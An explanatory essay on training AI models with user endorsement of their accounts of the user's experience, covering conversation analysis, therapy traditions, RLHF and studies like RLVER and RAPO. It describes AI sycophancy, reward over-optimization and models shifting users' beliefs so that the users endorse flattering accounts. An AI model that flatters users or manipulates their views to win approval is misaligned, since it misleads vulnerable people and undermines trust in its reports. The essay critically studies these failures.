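# Training AI models to describe a user's experience in terms the user endorses

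## What it means for a user to endorse an account of their experience

When a person describes a problem to an AI language model, the model usually begins by restating it. A restatement of what the person has said about their situation, feelings and reasons is an account of their experience. The person endorses the account when they judge that it describes the experience correctly. Developers can collect these judgements easily because the person is already in the conversation. They can use the judgements to test how well a model understands people, or to train the model to write accounts that more people endorse. Training is the more contentious use because a model can get a person's endorsement without understanding them.

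Such conversations are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude models, people asked for guidance on their own lives, and 12% of those requests concerned relationships. In a conversation about a relationship, the model usually has only one party's story.

### One message, five accounts

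Suppose a user writes: "My sister missed my graduation. She said it was work. I've stopped answering her calls." Suppose also that the user was hurt, half suspects that work was an excuse, and has not decided whether to break with the sister for good. None of that is in the message. A model might reply with any of these accounts:

- A close paraphrase: "Your sister wasn't at your graduation, she put it down to work, and you haven't been picking up when she calls."
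- A guess at what the user left unsaid: "It sounds as if her absence hurt, and you may not be sure that work was the real reason."
- A flattering account: "Your sister abandoned you on one of the biggest days of your life, and you're right to cut her off."
- A vague account: "Family can be complicated, and you're carrying a lot of mixed feelings."
- A wrong account: "You were relieved that she stayed away, and you'd like her to stop calling."

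Anyone who has the message can check the paraphrase, but only the user can check the guess. The wrong account contradicts nothing in the message's three sentences, so a stranger could not rule it out, though the user could reject it at once. The vague account is true of this user and of almost anyone with relatives. The flattering account describes a missed ceremony as abandonment and some unanswered calls as a settled decision, then adds a verdict that is not part of the user's experience. Anthropic found real replies of this type. Sycophancy (bending an answer towards what the user wants to hear) appeared in 25% of relationship conversations, and one common pattern was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong on the user's word alone.

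Any account of a user's experience changes what the user said. Sociologists who study conversation call these restatements formulations. *Formulations in first encounters* (Hak and de Boer, 1996) summarizes the classic analysis by John Heritage and Rod Watson, in which a formulation preserves some of what the speaker said, deletes some and transforms the rest. It may give the gist, as the paraphrase does, or draw out an implication, as the guess does. In both cases the original speaker is expected to confirm or correct it, and confirmations are "massively preferred". Saying "no" casts doubt on the conversation so far and can sound like a complaint about the listener's competence.

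Agreeing is therefore easier than disagreeing, at least between people. *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) includes a transcript in which a client says he wants the freedom to go sailing, go walking and meet people. The therapist sums this up as wanting to fill his days with things he loves doing once his life is sorted out. After half a second, he quietly says "yes". He may have agreed because she had put it better than he could, or because it was easier to go along. Users may feel less need to be polite to a chatbot, but it would be rash to assume they feel none.

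### What a "yes" can mean

A user who says "yes" to one of the five accounts could mean at least four things: that it matches what they said in their message; that it matches what they feel, including parts they never put into words; that they are glad the model agrees with them; or that they enjoyed reading the reply. Only the first two are endorsement in the strict sense, though the other two often accompany it.

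| Account | "That is what I said" | "That is what I feel" | "You agree with me" | "I like this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | Yes | Barely touches it | Gives no verdict | Perhaps |
| Guess at hurt and doubt | In part | Yes | Gives no verdict | Welcome to some, intrusive to others |
| Flattering | In part, with additions | The hurt, but not the decision | Yes | Likely |
| Vague | No | Loosely, as for most people | Gives no verdict | Perhaps |
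| Wrong | No | No | Gives no verdict | Unlikely |

A thumbs-up button would record the same response for each of the first four rows. A more specific question, such as "Did I describe this correctly?", would probably help, but people conflate the meanings themselves. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults. The studies either held listening quality constant or varied it separately from agreement, and speakers learned whether the listener agreed only after the conversation. Speakers consistently rated disagreeing listeners as worse listeners. The effect remained after controlling for how likeable the listener seemed, so liking alone did not explain it. Speakers credited disagreeing listeners with listening well in only one study, where the listeners expressed respect and interest and explained their disagreement in general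 terms. Even then, The Psychologist reported, speakers took this as a sign of partial agreement.

People can also mistake affirmation from an AI system for understanding. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone and style. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. These participants were more likely than the others to say they chose their chatbot because it understood them best, although nothing in the set-up made the affirming chatbot better at understanding people.

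Users also don't always like a reply more when it agrees with them more. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies at five levels of validation. Their trust in the AI and sense of its competence rose with moderate validation, then fell when it became excessive. So the flattering account of the sister could make a user who notices the flattery trust the AI less, but many users would not notice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 9,000 replies to distressed Reddit posts and found that comforting a person and agreeing with their view of events were nearly uncorrelated in the text. Yet lay raters caught only 60% of the cases of agreement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Those lay raters were reading replies to strangers, and a user who already believes that the sister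 behaved badly seems even less likely to recognise "abandoned" as an opinion.

Endorsement is distinct from both accuracy and perceived understanding. Accuracy is how well an account fits what the person experienced, judged by something other than their assent. Perceived understanding is how far a person reports feeling understood, usually on a questionnaire such as the CARE scale, on which patients rate a clinician's empathy. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent that estimates users' emotions as they talk, measured something close to both. Users' sense of being understood averaged 5.45 out of 7 and was only weakly related to the size of the agent's errors in estimating their emotions. Users never saw those estimates, so they were rating only the conversation. Still, an agent can evidently be quite wrong about a person's state in a given session and leave the person feeling understood.

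### From judgement to reward

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on human judgements. The model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, then optimize the language model to score highly on the reward model. Developers use a reward model because training generates far more outputs than people can rate.

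An early case happens to involve accounts of people's lives. In 2020 OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. It hired about 80 contractors, who compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one, and fitted a reward model to their choices. If that model gives summaries A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then its predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

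Equal scores mean that each summary has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead for A raises its chance to about 88%. The summarizer then went through a million rounds of writing a summary and receiving a score. The contractors came to prefer its summaries to the ones the posters had written of their own posts. That would be a clear success for news articles, but it is less clearly one for people's accounts of their own lives, because strangers were overruling the writer on what the writer had meant. OpenAI wrote that where people might disagree about the right behaviour, those affected by the technology should help define it and do some of the labelling.

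Training on endorsement would have users, instead of contractors, judge the model's account of their experience. A user's verdict can train a reward model or serve directly as the reward. A developer can also replace the user with a user simulator, a language model that plays a person with a given history and wishes and responds to the account in the user's place.

When endorsement is used only for evaluation, people judge the accounts but the model isn't trained on their judgments. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans and write up what each of them valued. They reported that 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and left training on the results to future work. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then judge an AI's picture of their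 values. By the end, thirteen were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun, Su and Wang also compared the AI's predicted answers to a 57-item values questionnaire with the participants' own. The match was moderate, and the AI tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition, which the participants' conviction alone would not have revealed.

Evaluation is not fully separate from training, because developers choose which model to release partly on the basis of evaluations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user feedback causing problems in both. An update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which probably pushed the model towards agreeable replies. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it, then withdrew it within days.

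A measure that works well as a test can go bad as a target. The usual short explanation is Goodhart's law, which Lambert gives in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the graduation example, suppose a model mostly writes paraphrases and honest guesses, with an occasional error. A "yes" is then decent evidence of accuracy, because users say "no" mainly when the model has made a mistake. If the model is trained to get more "yes" answers, it will make fewer mistakes, but it will also produce more of any other kind of account that people accept, including flattering and vague ones, which are easy to write and hard to refuse. The link between assent and accuracy held for the accounts the model used to write, but it may not hold for the new ones.

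Lambert calls this over-optimization: pushing on the stand-in first improves the real goal and then damages it. OpenAI's summarizer showed both stages. A 28-year-old had asked on Reddit whether he was too late to take up gymnastics. A summarizer that OpenAI had optimized too hard reported that he "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, a garbled sentence and a false account of a man who wanted to begin. The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

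reward = reward model's score − λ × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started and λ sets the price of moving. This limits how far the model travels. It contains no information about whether the accounts are true.

### Two ways to raise endorsement

A model can get more users to endorse its accounts by changing each account to suit the user. This is often desirable, as when a user says, "No, I haven't cut her off, I just can't talk to her yet", and the model corrects itself. But the model can also replace an accurate account with one the user would rather hear, and training based on users' assent rewards both changes equally.

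The damage also reaches users who don't want flattery. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model could not see which users these were. They then tested it on Reddit posts where the community had already decided who was at fault. For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers during training, the model cleared at-fault posters of blame 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Explicitly asking for honesty gave posters no measurable protection.

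The other way to get endorsement is to change the user to fit the account. Suppose the model tells the user, over several weeks, that their sister abandoned them. The user stops wavering and comes to see it that way. The flattering account was false at first, but it now describes what the user feels, and the user sincerely endorses it. It would then pass an accuracy check. Detecting the problem requires knowing what the user felt earlier and how the change came about.

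Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why training can favour this route. In their toy example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. Scoring every exposure by his original preferences removes that incentive, but a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences may go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

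Changing what a person believes, wants or remembers is not wrong in itself. The therapist who recast sailing and walking as a plan for life may have changed how her client saw his own wishes, and people go to therapy partly for that. Such a change is manipulation when it bypasses the person's judgement, and counting endorsements cannot distinguish manipulation from help.

### Who should judge

One view is that the user should decide whether an account is right. This view has roots in the work of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, and the strongest argument for it is the wrong account of the sister, which only the user can recognize as wrong. A rival tradition relies on trained observers. In motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps ambivalent people voice their own reasons for change, observers score the counsellor's statements against a manual. Such an observer could flag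 the verdict hidden in the flattering account even if the user was delighted with it, but could not directly know whether the user was relieved or hurt.

The other disagreement is about how to use the user's verdict. Some of the evidence above suggests keeping it out of the reward altogether, so that developers ask users for their verdicts and publish the figures but never train a model to raise them. A more permissive position allows endorsement as a reward within limits, for instance alongside an independent check on accuracy or a penalty for taking sides. The choice depends largely on how closely endorsement tracks accuracy before any training, and how much of that connection remains after a model has learned to seek endorsement.

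## The case for letting the speaker decide

Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred therapy, thought that people in an argument usually judge what they hear before they have understood it. As a remedy, he proposed in a 1951 talk at Northwestern University, described in The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025), that people restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings before they reply. Rogers and Roethlisberger (1991), in *Barriers and Gateways to Communication*, a reprint of a 1952 article, suggest that readers try this in their next argument with a spouse or friend. They say each person must restate what the previous speaker said "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction".

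The speaker judges only whether the listener has understood. Rogers imagined a labour dispute in which each side could state the other's case in terms the other accepted, without conceding anything. He also imagined a neutral group visiting two hostile countries and repeatedly summarizing each one's views until that country agreed that the summary described the situation "as it seems to you". A country could agree to such a summary and still be wrong about its neighbour. Likewise, the user whose sister missed the graduation could confirm that her absence felt like being abandoned, whatever the sister's reasons were.

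Rogers took decades to arrive at this view of his own therapy, as Arnold (2014) traces in *Behind the Mirror*. In 1942 he told therapists to build their restatements only from what the client had already said, and to keep their interpretations to themselves. By 1949 he was warning them not to phrase restatements as flat declarations, which would make the therapist the authority on what the client felt. By 1975 he cringed at the word "reflection" because so many people took it to mean parroting. In 1986, the year before he died, he proposed calling these responses "testing understandings". With each one, the therapist implicitly asks whether it is exactly right for the client and invites the client to correct it. Charles Truax's analysis of Rogers's sessions gives some reason to doubt that he was as neutral in practice.

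In a passage quoted in the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder*, Rogers also objected to courses that taught the technique by having students read a client's written words and pick the "correct" reflection from a multiple-choice list. A reward model trained on strangers' choices, like the one behind OpenAI's Reddit summaries, has much the same flaw.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized a more demanding rule, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The blog post *The best antidote for the tendency to caricature one’s opponent* reproduces Dennett's four steps for criticizing someone's view. The critic first restates the view so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, mentions anything learned from the other person, and only then may offer a rebuttal. The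 holder's endorsement is a condition for disagreeing, so a critic who follows the rules has no need to flatter. But the first step requires a restatement that improves on the original. This is a good standard for arguments but a riskier one for accounts of someone's experience, since a person may be grateful for a version that is clearer or more dignified than what they felt.

### Checking words against a felt sense

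In *The Client's Client* (1984), Eugene Gendlin, a pupil and collaborator of Rogers, describes asking clients whether a response was quite right and telling them not to agree out of politeness. Some checked only the wording and replied, "Yes, that's what I said." Gendlin thought it very important that they check the response against what he called a felt sense, an unclear feeling in the throat, chest, stomach or abdomen that takes in a whole situation and holds more than the person can yet say.

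In one of his examples, a client is angry, has explained why, and has nothing to add. After a silence, the client notices something heavy that "wants to stay angry", then realizes that without the anger they would let the situation slide, as they often had before. If told "You're angry", the client would have sincerely agreed, but that description would have missed the reason for staying angry, which mattered most.

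Gendlin reports that in recordings of therapy sessions, clients who later succeeded often stopped to check their own statements, unlike those who failed. A client might say "I feel helpless", pause, and decide that this was wrong. People who can do this may have been more likely to improve anyway, so the recordings don't establish that checking caused the success. Still, they suggest that people can judge descriptions of themselves with more or less care. According to Focusing Resources' *The Power of Listening*, Rogers's therapist listens to check the therapist's own understanding, while Gendlin's listens to help the client check within. Gendlin turned this checking into a teachable practice called focusing. In instructions published in Tricycle, the person tries out a word such as "tight" or "heavy", going back and forth between the word and the feeling until a small bodily signal shows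 that they fit.

All this makes the speaker a better but slower judge. Gendlin estimated that a third to a half of people have difficulty attending to the middle of their bodies, and he advised against simply agreeing with whatever comes up first. A user who taps "yes" two seconds after reading a chatbot's reply hasn't done this kind of checking. No one else can confirm that the words fit the feeling, and the easing that Gendlin describes might sometimes come from hearing something comforting.

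### What first-person authority covers

Philosophers have a more general argument for deferring to the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, one way that knowledge of one's own mind may be special is that people's statements about their own mental states carry a "special authority or presumption of truth", known as first-person authority. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with a joke about two behaviourists, who think that people know their minds only by observing behaviour. One greets the other with, "You feel fine! How do I feel?" The joke works because people don't need to observe their own behaviour to know that they are in pain.

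An account describes how a situation seems to a person and what they meant by their words. The argument for deferring to that person is that they know these things directly, whereas everyone else has to infer them from behaviour. So when a sincere speaker and an observer disagree about them, the observer should normally defer. People sometimes lie, misuse words or answer carelessly, but the observer needs a specific reason to overrule the speaker.

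The argument covers much less than a typical account contains. A single reply about the sister could include all of these claims:

| Claim in the account | What it concerns | Weight of the user's word |
|---|---|---|
| "You're hurt" | A present feeling | Very strong |
| "By 'stopped answering' you meant for now" | Meaning intended | Very strong |
| "You don't trust your sister" | A lasting attitude | Strong, but the user can be wrong |
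| "You're hurt because she always came first at home" | A cause | Some evidence |
| "She used work as an excuse" | Another person's motive | Little more than anyone's guess |
| "She wasn't at the ceremony" | An event | A witness's word |

The row on trust needs some defence, since people usually do know whom they trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate would sincerely endorse his account, but she would only be repeating his opinion. Experiments in which people endorse wrong accounts of themselves raise the same worry about other kinds of claim.

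A model can move almost any claim up the table by putting "you feel that" in front of it. This turns "she was selfish" from a judgement about the sister into a claim about the user. In 1946, Rogers and a co-author suggested that a counsellor say "You feel that she is pretty selfish" to a man who found his wife inconsiderate. The man has authority over whether he feels that, but "selfish" is harsher than "inconsiderate", and if he says "yes" he may be accepting the counsellor's word as much as reporting his own view. A developer who wants to rely on first-person authority would therefore do better to ask the user about each claim in an account than to ask for one verdict on the whole.

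### Checking accounts in research

Some qualitative researchers already do this through member checking, in which they take a transcript, summary or interpretation back to the people they interviewed and ask whether it is right. In their 1985 textbook *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba called it the most crucial technique for establishing that findings are credible.

Critics answer that participants may agree because they are polite, busy or in awe of the researcher, and that they may reject an accurate account because they regret what they said. Janice Morse and colleagues made the more basic objection in 2002 that researchers abstract their findings from many people's interviews, so no single participant has reason to recognize their own experience in the result.

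Defenders of member checking can answer Morse's objection by narrowing what they expect of the method. A participant can check an account of their own interview even if they can't check a theory built from fifty interviews. Researchers can also treat the participant's response as more data. If a participant objects, the researcher has to find out why, but may still keep the interpretation and report the objection beside it. This reply seems right, and member checking is best suited to accounts like a model's description of one user's situation. The reply does much less to address the risk that people will endorse an account out of politeness.

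In micro-phenomenological interviews, people repeatedly check the interviewer's description of their experience. Claire Petitmengin, who did much to develop the method, drew on earlier interview techniques by the psychologist Pierre Vermersch. The interviewer chooses one brief episode, often a few seconds long, and helps the person recall it in detail by asking questions that suggest no content, such as "What happened then?" At intervals the interviewer restates the whole description and asks whether it is accurate and whether anything is missing. The person corrects it or adds to it, and the interviewer restates it again. Because corrections are routine, people probably find it easier to say "no" here than in ordinary conversation. After many rounds, however, the person may remember the description better than the episode.

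### How well outsiders read people

Letting the speaker decide would matter less if outsiders could read people accurately. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 posts they had written in the past year and marked which emotions each post expressed, choosing any number from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

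Li and colleagues took the majority vote within each group of annotators and compared it with the author's labels. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotators also chose, and precision is the share of the annotators' labels that the author also chose. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect match scores 1. The figures are averages across the emotions.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad categories |
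|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| People like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models did best, mainly because they found more of the authors' emotions, though their choices were no more precise than those of people who resembled the authors. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad categories raised every score, since mistaking excitement for joy no longer counted as an error, but a large gap remained. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

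Some of the failures were probably unavoidable. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess the love, but little in the post suggests optimism. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024 and would probably score higher, but they can't recover what an author left out unless they ask the author, which the annotators had no chance to do.

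Agreement among the observers was also a poor guide to accuracy. On average, all five models agreed in 84% of posts about whether a given emotion was present, compared with 70% for the human annotators. A developer who saw only the models' answers might have thought they were reliable.

Li and colleagues used the labels that authors gave their own posts as the standard, so the study does not show that those labels were right. Two of the researchers reviewed the labels, with a senior colleague settling disagreements, and judged that 9.2% clearly did not match the post. They kept these in the analysis because nobody could verify what the author had felt. The authors were also labelling posts up to a year old, and were asked what the post expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing it. Some of the gap is surely noise, since an author who labelled the same post twice might choose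 differently. Even so, the scores are low enough that a developer should not assume outside annotators can stand in for the user.

### What a "no" is worth

The most modest version of the case assumes only that speakers notice some mistakes nobody else would, even if they aren't reliable judges. A listener can then find errors by restating what the speaker said, and may learn more when the speaker rejects the restatement than when they accept it.

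Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that 70% of a model's accounts of users' experiences are right. Users accept 95% of the right ones and, because agreeing is easier than objecting, 50% of the wrong ones. A "yes" then raises the chance that an account is right from 70% to about 82%, while a "no" lowers it to about 19%. Users who say "no" also tend to offer a correction, which the model can use in its next attempt.

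The case for letting the speaker decide depends on people feeling free to object. In a commentary in the 1991 reprint of Rogers and Roethlisberger's article, John Gabarro thought the article too optimistic about this. An employee weighs a manager's motives and discretion before speaking openly, and a manager may fear hearing only what the employee thinks is welcome. The case also depends on people rarely rejecting accurate accounts, and they are more likely to reject one that is unflattering. When the account concerns someone else's motives, such as a sister's, the speaker's "no" has no more authority than a "yes" would.

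The account also has to be specific enough to be wrong. A user could easily reject a guess about their doubts, but they will rarely reject a vague account, even if the model has misunderstood them.

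## How models are trained on the user's own verdict

Training a model on users' verdicts takes many verdicts, preferably several on the same moment in a conversation, so that training can compare one account with another. Real users rarely provide several, because they usually see only one reply. The user whose sister missed the graduation reacts to the reply she reads, and can't go back to find out how she would have reacted to three others. In 2024, two research teams addressed this by asking recruited participants to judge statements. In 2025 and 2026, other teams replaced the user with a language model, which can generate reactions to as many replies as the developer likes.

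### Real people judging statements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for writing statements that a divided group would endorse. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements. A second, the personalized reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and shows the group the winners. The participants then rank those statements themselves and criticize the top one, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised set.

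The reward model learned to predict people's rankings by training on real ones. The training sample was 2,110 people, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a small and already dated model, yet Tessler and colleagues found evidence that it outperformed a prompted version of the much more modern Gemini 1.5 Pro. The essay attributes this mainly to the training on human preferences. Today's models might close the gap, but the result is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose model can predict people's verdicts as well as a model trained on them.

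In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants who could earn a bonus, not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones in about two thirds of cases. A version of the machine that wasn't given their criticisms did worse, so they were not just favouring whatever came later.

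This endorsement differs from a user's endorsement of an account of their experience, because participants were answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" about a political position. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but found no statistical difference in whether they fairly summarized the group's opinions. So the machine's statements got more agreement without being measurably fairer summaries. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. That is a good result for a group seeking common ground, but with an account of someone's own life, it would be hard to tell whether the account had expressed their view better or replaced it.

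The essay proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes, and having the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure. It also suggests that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements that are too general to be informative.

Klingefjord and colleagues came closer to having people judge descriptions of themselves. Their chatbot asked people about choices they had made and described each value on a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. The list leaves out anything that matters only as a means. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second would go on the card.

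This much detail makes a card easy to reject. One card about honesty describes matching claims to the strength of the evidence, while another describes noticing when words clash with an inner sense of truth. A person could recognize themselves in one and not the other, whereas almost anyone would accept "you value honesty". Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards. They also said the interview gave them a better idea of what mattered to them, so some were probably endorsing a view the interview helped to form. Klingefjord and colleagues then asked which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and combined the answers into a "moral graph" that developers could use as a training target.

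*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) applies the same idea to everyday facts. Its system observes what a person does on their computer and writes propositions about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system gives a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that a friend has invited the user to a wedding, and 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. The researchers then checked the scores against how accurate the propositions were for the participants. If the scores are well calibrated, about four in ten of the propositions with a confidence of 0.4 should be right. This approach suits accounts of experience rather well, because a user can reject a tentative guess without that counting as a failure.

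### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model entirely on the reactions of simulated users. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays each user from a written profile, which contains a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model in training, the simulator works out how this person would feel about it, writes down the person's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes the person's next message. The conversation ends when the user reaches their emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is

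reward = final emotion score / 100.

The profile of the user with the absent sister might state that they are hurt, half suspect an excuse and have not decided whether to break off contact. If the honest guess leaves the simulated user with a mood score of 70 and the flattering account leaves them at 85, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.85. Training then moves the model towards flattery, even though the profile shows that the flattering account is false. A developer could check accounts directly against the profile, which is not possible with real users because they have no such profile. RLVER uses the profile only indirectly, through its effect on the simulated user's mood.

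The "VE" in RLVER stands for "verifiable emotion". In mathematics, a verifiable reward is one that a program can check against a known answer. Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning about the profile and the conversation, which a researcher can read. That makes the reward easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would have felt the same way. They report that the score correlates strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire. If that correlation holds, the score probably measures something closer to perceived understanding than to accuracy.

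Training raised Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that uses the same emotion score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and a version that didn't reached 61.7. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the test, so the model learned to please DeepSeek-V3's portrayal of a person in distress. The results don't establish how it would do with real people in distress.

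It is also unclear how much the model learned about describing people. Its instructions were to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to them. As training went on, it praised users more, while advice stayed rare. It also used much more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", which grew eightfold in the best model. This category includes restating the person's problem and working out a hidden intention, which are both part of writing a good account, but it also includes sharing something about oneself that agrees with the person's view. The increase could reflect better descriptions, more agreement or both.

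Wang and colleagues got a worse model when they trained it with simulated users who were harder to please, a change one might expect to discourage easy flattery. The demanding users accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52% and revealed less about their feelings and needs. The model trained with them scored 66.4, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with easier users. Even when tested on the demanding users, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the other model. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Many real users are probably reserved too, so the same problem could arise with real verdicts.

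### Comparing several reactions

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to the Echo*, introduced Reaction Aware Policy Optimization, or RAPO. They object to rewards based on expert rubrics because a model can earn full marks by repeating "I'm sorry to hear that. That must be really hard" while the user loses interest. RAPO therefore scores a reply together with the reaction it gets. Its objective is to maximize the average value of

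F(x, a, u),

where x is the conversation so far, a is the model's reply, u is the user's reaction to that reply, and F measures the quality of the whole exchange. An ordinary reward would depend only on x and a.

The training data come from ESConv, a set of 1,295 emotional support conversations in which trained annotators played both sides. GPT-4o first picks out 5,412 of roughly 13,000 turns, dropping small talk and stock sympathy. Training on each of these turns then has four steps:

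1. The model writes four candidate replies.
2. A user simulator, fine-tuned to play people in distress, reacts to each one.
3. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, reads all four replies and reactions together. It gives each reply a rank, a written critique and a score between 0 and 1, with no ties.
4. The scores of all four replies and the critique of the worst one are used to update the model.

Three passes through the data require about 65,000 reactions, which is more than anyone could easily collect from people in distress.

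RAPO converts the scores into what is known as a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four accounts of the graduation message get these scores. The scores average 0.6, and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.22.

| Account | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| Guess at hurt and doubt | 0.7 | +0.45 |
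| Close paraphrase | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −1.34 |

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. The paraphrase therefore becomes less likely, although nothing in it is false, because the simulated user preferred two other accounts. The absolute size of the scores hardly matters. If the four accounts had scored 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, their advantages would have been the same, and training would still have favored the highest-scoring accounts even though all four scored low.

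The written critiques add detail that a score can't carry. The system gives the model its worst reply again, this time with the user's reaction and the critique, and computes how likely the model now finds each word. Training then nudges the model's ordinary predictions, made without any feedback, towards these better-informed ones. A critique that the reply offered advice too early can in this way make the advice less likely while leaving the rest of the reply alone. The full objective is

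total = objective from the scores − η × gap between the ordinary and informed predictions,

where η sets the weight of the verbal feedback. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.001.

Verbal feedback is in principle well suited to correcting accounts, because a simulated user could object that they haven't cut their sister off and the critique could pass this on. But the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 put little emphasis on this. DeepSeek-R1 is told to act "as a real user" and penalize a list of faults, which includes formulaic empathy, repetition and reinforcing the user's negative emotions, but not misdescribing the user. The paper's opening illustration has the same gap. A user says that they feel overwhelmed because their presentation failed, and the reply that makes them feel better is "You worked really hard, you're already great!", although they hadn't mentioned how hard they worked.

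Ye and colleagues tested RAPO on two benchmarks. In EmoHarbor, GPT-4o simulates users with 100 different profiles and rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions. ESC-Eval uses the same user simulator as RAPO's training, and a separate model gives ratings from 0 to 4. The two main baselines, GRPO and CPO, used expert rubrics. GRPO, which introduced the group-relative advantage, scored each reply against the rubric, while CPO compared the replies with one another.

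| Benchmark and model | No extra training | GRPO | CPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoHarbor, Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
| EmoHarbor, Qwen-3-8B | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| EmoHarbor, Llama-3-8B | 2.99 | 2.59 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| ESC-Eval, Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.27 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| ESC-Eval, Qwen-3-8B | 1.93 | 1.89 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| ESC-Eval, Llama-3-8B | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

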